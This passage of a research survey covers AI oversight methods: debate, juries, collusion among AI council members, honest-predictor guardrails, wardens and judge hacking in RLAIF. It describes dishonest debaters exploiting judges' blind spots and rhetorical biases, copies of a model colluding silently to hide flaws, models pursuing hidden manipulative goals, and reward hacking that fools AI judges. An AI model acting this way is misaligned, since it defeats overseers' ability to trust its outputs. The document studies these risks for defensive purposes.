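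However, some true claims then become impossible to defend. If the rules limit ρ to 10, Alice loses with a correct proof that has 100 essential steps, unless she can find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this trade-off as long as human judgement is a black box that the protocol can query but not inspect. They consider the restriction reasonable because a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements is suspect anyway.

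For the medical society, this means debate suits a recommendation that rests on a dozen trials and would still hold without one or two of them. It suits a ten-step dose calculation much less well, because an error in any step changes the result, but a computer can check that calculation without a debate.

### A judge with a blind spot

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these theorems treat the human's answers as correct by definition. At best, then, debate reaches the verdict that follows from the judge's answers, including the mistaken ones.

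Narrowing the question makes such mistakes more dangerous, because the debaters help to choose which claim reaches the judge. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper on "judge hacking" by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win. An error is systematic if the judge makes it every time. A judge who misreads a table because of tiredness will probably get it right if asked again, but a judge who always mistakes a relative reduction in risk for an absolute one will repeat the error, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards that kind of claim.

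Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of claims, but a debate could end at any of a thousand. The judge would wrongly side with a dishonest debater on about ten of them, and the debater needs to reach only one. High average accuracy therefore gives little protection if a debater can steer the debate to a claim the judge gets wrong. People have habits that a debater could exploit. In an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

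Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury might help, since the dishonest debater would have to mislead most of the jurors with the same claim. If each of five jurors misjudges 1% of claims and their blind spots are unrelated, a majority will misjudge only about one claim in 100,000. The figure stays at 1% if all five have the same blind spot. A common cause of error has the same effect in voting theory, but in a debate the dishonest debater is also searching for the shared blind spot.

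Even a diverse jury may only make it harder to search for a claim that would mislead a majority of jurors. If one in 100,000 claims would do so, a million reachable claims would still include about ten. Voudouris and colleagues also leave several questions open, including whether jurors should discuss the case and whether juries should mix people with AI models.

### Would the members collude?

If the only goal of each debater in a zero-sum game is to win, they have no reason to collude, because neither gains by letting the other win. But if both also have the goal of keeping people from noticing a flaw they share, they might both avoid mentioning it in the debate.

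Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion a losing strategy, even among superintelligent and entirely selfish systems. He focuses on systems that answer questions, and compares conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
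|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | there are few | there are many |
| Defectors | partial collusion is enough | one defector can ruin it |
| Similarity | they share histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | any two can exchange information | information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | they are repeated and visible to the others | each is made once, with little visible |
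| Knowledge | everyone knows the circumstances | members lack knowledge that matters for strategy |

Drexler mainly argues that good designers would choose most of the right-hand column anyway. Diverse critics find more mistakes than similar ones. A fixed model that answers separate questions has no history of favours to return. A system trained for one task often needs no information about the wider situation.

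The number of defectors needed to break collusion depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose each of five critics would join a cover-up 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five would join 33% of the time, but at least three would join 94% of the time. A cover-up would therefore usually succeed if it needed only a majority, but usually fail if a single objection could stop it. This gives the society another reason to let one objection stop a recommendation, at least where the extra false alarms are tolerable.

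Other features of a council can help collusion. Members who read each other's views before voting have an open channel of communication. A shared memory records how each member behaved before, so members can learn who tends to keep quiet. Deliberation and shared records may make honest members more accurate, but they also move the council towards Drexler's left-hand column.

The main reply to Drexler is that similar models may not need to communicate to collude. In an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, people imagined having to meet someone in New York without an agreed place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to think of it too. A model has even more information about its partner when the partner is a copy of itself. Before deciding whether to report a flaw in the copy's work, it can work out what it would do in the copy's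 place. If it would stay quiet, it can expect the copy to do the same for it.

Drexler himself lists similarity as a factor that makes collusion easier, so the disagreement is about how different the models must be and whether designers can make them that different. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, often through similar methods, so a council with models from three companies might still have members similar enough to predict one another.

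However, silent coordination probably has limits. Two models could separately settle on keeping quiet about a flaw, because that plan is simple. To falsify some of sixty recommendations together, each would have to guess which ones the other would choose and how it would hide the changes. One member that doesn't go along could expose either plan. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger against elaborate conspiracies than against shared silence. Neither side has a formal proof, and his case also assumes that designers can control what information each system receives. This control is harder with an agent that browses the web and keeps its own notes than with a system that answers one question at a time.

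### One model built to be honest

Persuasion and collusion are worries because council members may have goals other than finding the truth. Instead of setting such models against each other, developers could try to build a single model with no incentive to mislead anyone.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to attempt this, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its planned model, Scientist AI, would have no goals, memory or drive to survive, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). It would be designed only to understand the world and make honest predictions about it. It would first serve as a guardrail for other systems, estimating the probability that an action could cause harm and blocking the action if the risk crossed a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

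If this worked, it would avoid several of the problems with councils. Training a debater to win also trains it to persuade, which a dishonest debater can use to exploit a judge. A model that only predicts isn't rewarded for changing anyone's mind. It also has no goals that collusion would serve, so even identical copies could safely check different parts of a guideline. The medical society would learn more from a well-founded "70% likely" than from a vote of three to two.

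This assumes that the training produces what its designers intend. A model can give excellent predictions in every test and still have learned a goal that affects its behavior only in situations the tests did not cover. To show that Scientist AI has no such goals, LawZero would need more evidence than a good record of predictions.

The guardrail also needs accurate estimates of very small risks. Suppose it blocks every action with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm. If the systems it watches take a million actions a day, each just below that threshold, it could correctly allow them all, and about 100 a day would still cause harm. Someone has to decide what counts as harm and set the threshold with the total harm in mind.

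Like the judge of a debate, a guardrail can have blind spots. An agent that tries many versions of a harmful plan may eventually find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. This can happen even with an honest guardrail, because honest predictions can still be wrong. A second guardrail that errs on different plans would help, for the same reason that a diverse jury would.

Drexler considers it unnecessary to guarantee that one superintelligent system behaves well, because people can divide the work of proposing, choosing, carrying out and overseeing plans among separate systems. He also considers such a guarantee insufficient, since careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous. But his design still includes honest predictors. He describes question-answering systems without goals of their own as integral to it. Similarly, a Scientist AI used as a guardrail would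 form a small council with the system it watches and would hold a veto.

### One model whose answers must pass checks

We can also use a single model without trusting it by making it prove its answers. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies. The verifier should usually accept a true claim, and should rarely accept a false one no matter what the prover does.

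Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a time-limited verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. The 2018 theorem shows that debate reaches the same class with two debaters, so for a fully specified computation, adding the second debater does not expand the set of problems the judge can solve. The second debater matters when the task involves asking a person or looking something up in a database, because the classic single-prover method relies on transforming the steps of the computation mathematically, which nobody can do with a person's judgement.

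Chen and colleagues found two cases where one prover is still enough. In the first, the answers from the person or database follow a simple algebraic pattern. In the second, the task is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers doesn't change the result. If more than 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, a random check of about 300 answers has a 95% chance of exposing a false result, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. The protocol makes the prover commit to a record at the start so that it cannot tailor its answers to the questions.

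Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this cannot work for every task, because the verifier has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right. To make a task more robust, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, so even the single-model approach may end up using a small panel of people.

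Li and colleagues found nearly the same boundary for debate with realistic debaters. They note that Chen and colleagues' robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, but that neither result contains the other. The single-prover protocol needs a full plan of the computation at the start, while debaters can work out how to break down the question as they go. The theoretical case for a second model is therefore narrower than the PSPACE theorem suggests, and an opponent is most useful when the structure of the argument is not known in advance.

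If the medical society's draft has 400 citations, the society would have to check 380 to be 95% sure of catching a single invented one. If at least 5% were invented, it would need to check only about 60 at random to be 95% sure of noticing. The claim that fewer than 5% are invented is therefore robust in a way that the claim that none are invented is not. One trusted person with a library subscription could do the 60 checks without a debate or a council.

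Zhang and colleagues designed their protocol to allow for a human checker who may also make mistakes. The person chooses one check at a time, the model supplies the details, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. A score starts at 1 and rises with every pass. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

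A pass raises the score more when a false claim is less likely to pass. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the least chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and each pass divides the score by that bound. If *q* is 50% and *c* is 98%, the bound is 51%, so each pass almost doubles the score. Five passes in a row bring it to 29, which is enough.

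Zhang and colleagues proved that a false claim is then accepted at most 5% of the time, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. But a true claim must also pass every check. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the person works correctly 98% of the time, the proof guarantees only about an 86% chance of accepting a true claim after five checks. More checks would reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

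Several small checks can still be better than one big one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person verifies the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with a fixed amount of effort. Redoing the multiplication would be an exact check, but the person might make a mistake, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, redoing it also met their 5% target for accepting a wrong product.

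Few tasks have such powerful tests. Suppose an organiser checks whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements by picking one at random each time. If the schedule violates only one, each check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, so the organiser needs 299 checks to get the risk of missing it below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take about a third of the work and would certainly find the violation, assuming no mistakes.

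The protocol also needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and limits on both kinds of error that hold against any strategy the model might use. Replacing the person with an AI judge does not supply those limits, because a judge's average accuracy on a test doesn't show which false claims an adversarial prover could get it to accept. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models as prover and verifier, using two sets of very hard exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

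The society could set such limits for whether a citation in the guideline exists or a dose matches the product label, but nobody knows how to set one for whether the evidence justifies "should" rather than "consider". Even if a model answered every question about that wording fluently, the society could not calculate how many good answers were enough.

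## Experiments on debate with human judges and mixed panels

The theory of debate treats the judge's answers as correct. Experiments can show what happens when the judge is an ordinary person who may start out mistaken. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most useful for councils because it tested single judges, groups of people, AI panels and mixed panels on the same kind of debate. It covered 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by AI models.

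### How the main experiment worked

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as lab-grown embryo models and exascale computers. Each topic had a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of related narrower claims. For supersonic aircraft, the true general claim was that people have built them, and the false one was that nobody has managed to do so reliably. In one of the narrower pairs, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for early research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second answer.

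Participants first chose between the two general claims, which let the researchers balance people with true beliefs against people with false ones. They then chose between two narrower claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate about those claims, they answered again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each debate, one for each side, in three rounds with at most 100 words per speech. Each person judged only one debate and had to answer without looking anything up. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one claim, true or false, and the participant could question it.

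The balance matters because high accuracy after a debate is weak evidence that the debate helped if most judges already knew the answer. If nearly all the judges started out wrong, the experiment could not show whether debate also leads them to abandon correct answers.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

| Procedure | Verdicts counted | Right beforehand | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
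|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority of three people | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

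Of the 92 people who only judged a debate, 38 had the right answer beforehand and 53 had it afterwards. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. A larger share changed their answers in consultancy, where 18 of the 80 participants abandoned a right answer and 16 corrected a wrong one. The consultant argued for the false claim about half the time, so this is roughly what would happen if people tended to follow the consultant. Consultancy participants still became more confident, with their average rising from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who read a debate.

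The final scores alone do not show that debate is better. The gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance in groups of this size, and the debate group started ten points lower. With only two possible answers, random guessing could have raised that group from 41% to 50%. However, the debates did carry some information about the truth, because the judges gave up about one in three of their wrong answers and one in ten of their right ones. Random guessing would have made them give up both at the same rate.

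The other two debate groups in the table read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion began. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. This ten-point gain is a better estimate than the sixteen points from the first group alone, and the larger sample puts the final accuracy clearly above chance. The gain ranged from 4 to 16 points across the three groups under the same procedure, which shows how much results can vary between groups of about a hundred people.

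People were still wrong about four times in ten. In the first debate group, those who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but still did worse than a coin toss. These were laypeople judging unfamiliar topics, and a bowel specialist judging a bowel guideline would probably be more accurate from the start. The experiment doesn't show whether debate would then help as much, or whether it would mainly create doubt about answers that were already right.

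A further 89 people read a debate on one narrow question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, they might read about American flight bans and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after, a difference that could be due to chance. If debate changes people's understanding of a topic, a council might not need to debate every recommendation separately, but this result is too weak to rely on.

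Confidence after the debate was a more practical signal. In the first two debate groups, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in those groups. A council could accept such verdicts and escalate the others, though it would have to escalate many of them. At a cut-off of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met the cut-off.

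### Adding people and models to the jury

The two voting results in the table come from groups whose members never met. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any human procedure, 65.3%, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. The improvement over single judges is also about what Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time.

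The average combines groups with very different results. After the debate, trios in which most members had started with the true general belief reached the right verdict 83% of the time by simple majority. Trios in which most had started with the false belief did so only 42% of the time, although this was double their score before the debate. Voting tends to preserve a mistake that most members started with, though it can cancel out a mistake made by only one.

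Discussion did not measurably improve on this. In one experiment, groups of two to four people chatted by text for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a neutral coordinator to keep everyone involved. Of 127 people, one fewer was right after the chat than before, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the medical society let its members talk before voting, they might become more confident in their verdict without being more likely to be right.

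The mixed panels had one person and two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Of 105 people, 53 were right at the start, 57 after the debate and 60 after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against mixed panels because Carro and colleagues assigned each model to argue for one of the two claims, so the person was in effect reading a second debate with the same sides as the first. The study did not test panels in which each model gave its own opinion, and these might do better or worse.

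### The same debates before AI judges

AI judges posed a different problem because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate, so it had little to gain, and its accuracy fell to 79% afterwards, though that drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72% to 48%, largely because it favoured whichever argument it read first. After the debate, it was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when it came second.

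Carro and colleagues created disagreement among judges by instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate tended to push each group further towards its assigned belief. Judges with the true belief went from 91% to 93%, and judges with the false one from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 50% to 60% overall. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. The results may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions as much as how they weigh arguments.

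The study then put three or seven of these judges on a panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Nearly all of the loss came from panels with a majority of true believers, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Scoring may explain part of the loss, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed as wrong. These were about 4% of the panels, or 16 out of 386, and the number of right verdicts fell by 19. A real council could escalate a deadlock to a person, so forced consensus may be less harmful than the drop in accuracy suggests.

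Without forced consensus, the effect of deliberation depended on the panel's makeup. On seven-member panels of identical models, judges' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. On seven-member panels drawn from five different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, a statistically clear gain. Part of that gain reversed an earlier loss, since the debate had lowered those judges' accuracy from 61.3%. The diverse judges were also instructed to adopt different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped. The study also didn't test a simple vote on diverse panels, which would have taken less compute than a discussion.

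How judges changed their minds helps explain the difference. On panels of seven identical models, 17% of minority judges who held the correct answer gave it up during deliberation, while only 9% of minority judges who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one. The pattern reversed on diverse panels, where 11% gave up the correct answer and 28% switched to it. Three-member panels showed the same tendencies less clearly, and their reversal could be due to chance.

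Identical judges mostly moved towards the majority, whether it was right or not. On three-member panels without forced consensus, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. If the medical society used three copies of one model, letting them talk could remove the lone correct objection that a single-objection rule is meant to catch. Expanding the panels from three to seven judges did not reliably improve results under any procedure.

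None of these judges was among the strongest models of late 2026, and non-experts wrote the claims, which no specialists checked. The questions were also simple in structure. A judge needed to know a fact or recognise a good argument for it, rather than follow the kind of long chain of reasoning that causes problems for debate in theory.

### Debaters who play on the judge's habits

Unlike Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use particular rhetorical tricks, to find out how far these move human judges. They built 68 debates from four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick while the other argued normally. The tricks were padding, jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first idea they hear. The facts of the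 case stayed the same.

The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, compared with a debate without tricks. Moving a trick from one side to the other therefore changed the verdicts by about 17 points. The tricks helped both the true and the false side, but in a real dispute the dishonest debater has more reason to use them. A loss of 8.6 points would cancel most of the ten-point gain from Carro and colleagues' debates, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

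Only 30% of participants who saw a trick could tell which side had used it. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. Careful people may both look for physical evidence and reach better verdicts, so telling judges to focus on it might not help, though it would be easy to try.

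Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swung at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point effect is probably larger than a typical piece of jargon would have. But training debaters to win would also select for tricks that work. Speaking order could also have affected the results. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of that gap may come from two mysteries being harder.

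No single trick had a statistically clear effect by itself, with estimates between 7 and 11 points. Presentation seems to matter, but it is unclear which kind matters most. This fits the theoretical worry about judges with blind spots, although the researchers chose the tricks themselves and did not test whether debaters would learn to use them in training.

### A warden that advises the person

A council could also protect its human members by adding a model that doesn't argue for any side. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI system and privately warns the person about manipulation. This "warden" cannot block or edit anything, so the person still makes the decision.

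In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI model. They hired one of two candidates, chose an investment fund, picked a business strategy for a board meeting, and decided what file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with a high broker's fee. Half of the design included a warden. The model achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was large for investments, file access and the board meeting, but smaller and statistically uncertain for hiring, where the warden was worse at spotting manipulation.

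The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash. That bears on the main question of scalable oversight, since people will want to use models they understand well to watch stronger ones. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models took the person's place. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. The weak warden therefore provided most of the benefit of the more capable one.

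False alarms were the main drawback. When the AI model was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the model was helping them towards. Some of these changes did little harm, for example when people sent a coding agent single files instead of giving it access to a whole folder. In hiring, however, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

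Whether the warden is worth adding depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in ten is adversarial, adding the warden to a hundred conversations prevents about 3.5 bad decisions and spoils about 7.7 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about one conversation in five is adversarial. A society that expects its drafting model to be honest nearly all the time would have reason to add a warden only if the warden were much more accurate, or if the society considered a successful manipulation far worse than an unnecessary doubt.

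It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a second model. In the simulations, instructing the target to be sceptical worked almost as well as many wardens, though several wardens did better. The experiment with people had no group that received only a written warning. Nobody trained the adversary to get past the warden or gave the warden a goal of its own. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so a faulty or dishonest one might have considerable influence.

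### When people and AI beat either alone

In all of these experiments, a person gets arguments or advice from AI and then decides. There is much more evidence about that arrangement outside debate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI, whichever did better alone.

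The most important factor was whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. One of the pooled studies included two tasks that illustrate this, and its AI system was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the system gave.

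Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, advice from models will become harder to use well as the models improve, because they will outperform people at more tasks.

A 2024 trial with 50 doctors trained in family, internal or emergency medicine supports the same conclusion. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

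More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Later studies have collected the person's and the AI's judgments separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same verdict as a majority vote of two people and one model, but it needs the second person only when the first two disagree.

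Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, with more than 41,000 human decisions. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. This is because people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person judging independently sided with the correct AI 71% of the time.

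The same independence hurts when the AI is wrong. People who received mistaken advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead a model often mislead people too. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong stayed unchanged, the advantage would disappear with an AI that was right only about 53% of the time.

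The procedure does not always beat the best member. Where the AI alone was more accurate than people with advice, independent judging narrowed the gap but did not always close it. The procedure also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Because Berger and colleagues recombined answers that people had already given, the results do not show how people would behave if they knew they had a model and a colleague as backup.

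Mixed groups beat both people and models in a study of medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each doctor or model gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A program matched different names for the same disease, then added up the lists, giving more weight to more accurate sources and higher-ranked answers.

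The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding one doctor still improved their accuracy. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a doctor's list included it about a third of the time. This is the low error correlation that voting theory relies on, and it came from combining doctors with models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors also helped more than adding another doctor. However, the models dated from around early 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer of the diagnoses a doctor would catch.

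People also share errors. In a cancer diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes by committees assembled from their answers were right 70.5% of the time, well short of the 75.6% expected if errors were independent. Giving everyone the same AI adviser could cause shared errors, but it can also correct errors that people already share. In this experiment, a measure of how often people made the same errors fell from 47 to 26 when they had AI help during the task.

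Another way to combine people and AI is to divide the cases between them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this with 1,918 sentences from AI answers. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate up to 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

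On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the order reversed, with people right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set. This is escalation as the term is used for councils, and it beat the best member because people were more accurate on the cases they received.

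Jain and colleagues then gave the human raters help from the AI that had been unsure. The raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found worked better, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This suggests that the medical society's specialist should see the passages a model found in the trials before seeing the model's conclusions.

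As the raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. If a council tests its division of labour only once, when its human members are new to the work, the assistance it gives them could later make them less accurate too.

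## Experiments with AI judges, and debate as a training signal

In Carro and colleagues' study, where debate gave the weaker AI judges no consistent gain, each verdict settled one question and did not change the debaters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, by contrast, one model answers many questions, another judges the answers, and training makes the first more likely to give the kinds of answer the judge approved. If the judge mistakenly approves one kind of bad answer, the model will give that kind of answer more often, so a rare mistake can become common.

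Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, which had no answer key, accepted the solution.

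Wang trained two small models against various judges, in twelve pairings. The judge's approval rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. With one mid-sized judge, approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a very small judge, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the problem there, but the smaller model still did not clearly improve.

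### How a model finds a judge's weak spot

Some AI judges mark a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which of a judge's many flaws a model will exploit first. They predicted this by multiplying how often the model already produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. In their experiments, the model wrote 256 answers per training step. At that rate, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time would earn about one. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it began with the trick that had the highest product.

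This happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven honest attempts fail, an eighth that tricks the judge scores above the average and is reinforced. Exploitation on hard problems is a concern for oversight because that is where people most need help from AI judges. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training data. Without the planted tricks, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

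A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to this risk. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while a related judge was 93.3% accurate and accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run.

### Training against a critic

Debate is supposed to defeat such tricks by having an opponent expose them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text the debaters were quoting, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker gains when the judge could see everything. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but made them defend the wrong answer half the time. In later work, the model chooses its own answer, and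 researchers measure whether training improves those answers.

The most informative of these experiments is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge had no answer key and did not change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the judge was then supervising a stronger model.

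In the one-sided format, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The critique format adds a critic, which argues against the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge decides. The rebuttal format adds a reply from the solver. The same model plays both solver and critic. The judge votes eight times on each case, and if six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

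Kenton and colleagues had the answer key, so they could track how well the judge was doing. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its score is 0.73. If the solver learns to fool the judge, so that the judge accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the judge's accuracy falls only to 79%, but its score falls to 0.34.

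In the one-sided format, the judge's score fell steadily, and its approvals kept rising after the solver's accuracy had started to decline. With a critic, the judge's score held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% in the one-sided format and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, but that is only two percentage points. Staying near the peak is the more useful result, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

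The evidence consists of three one-sided runs, four runs with a critic and one run with the answer key. The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with a critic stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning might explain part of the delay in hacking, although the solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse afterwards.

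### The tricks that remained

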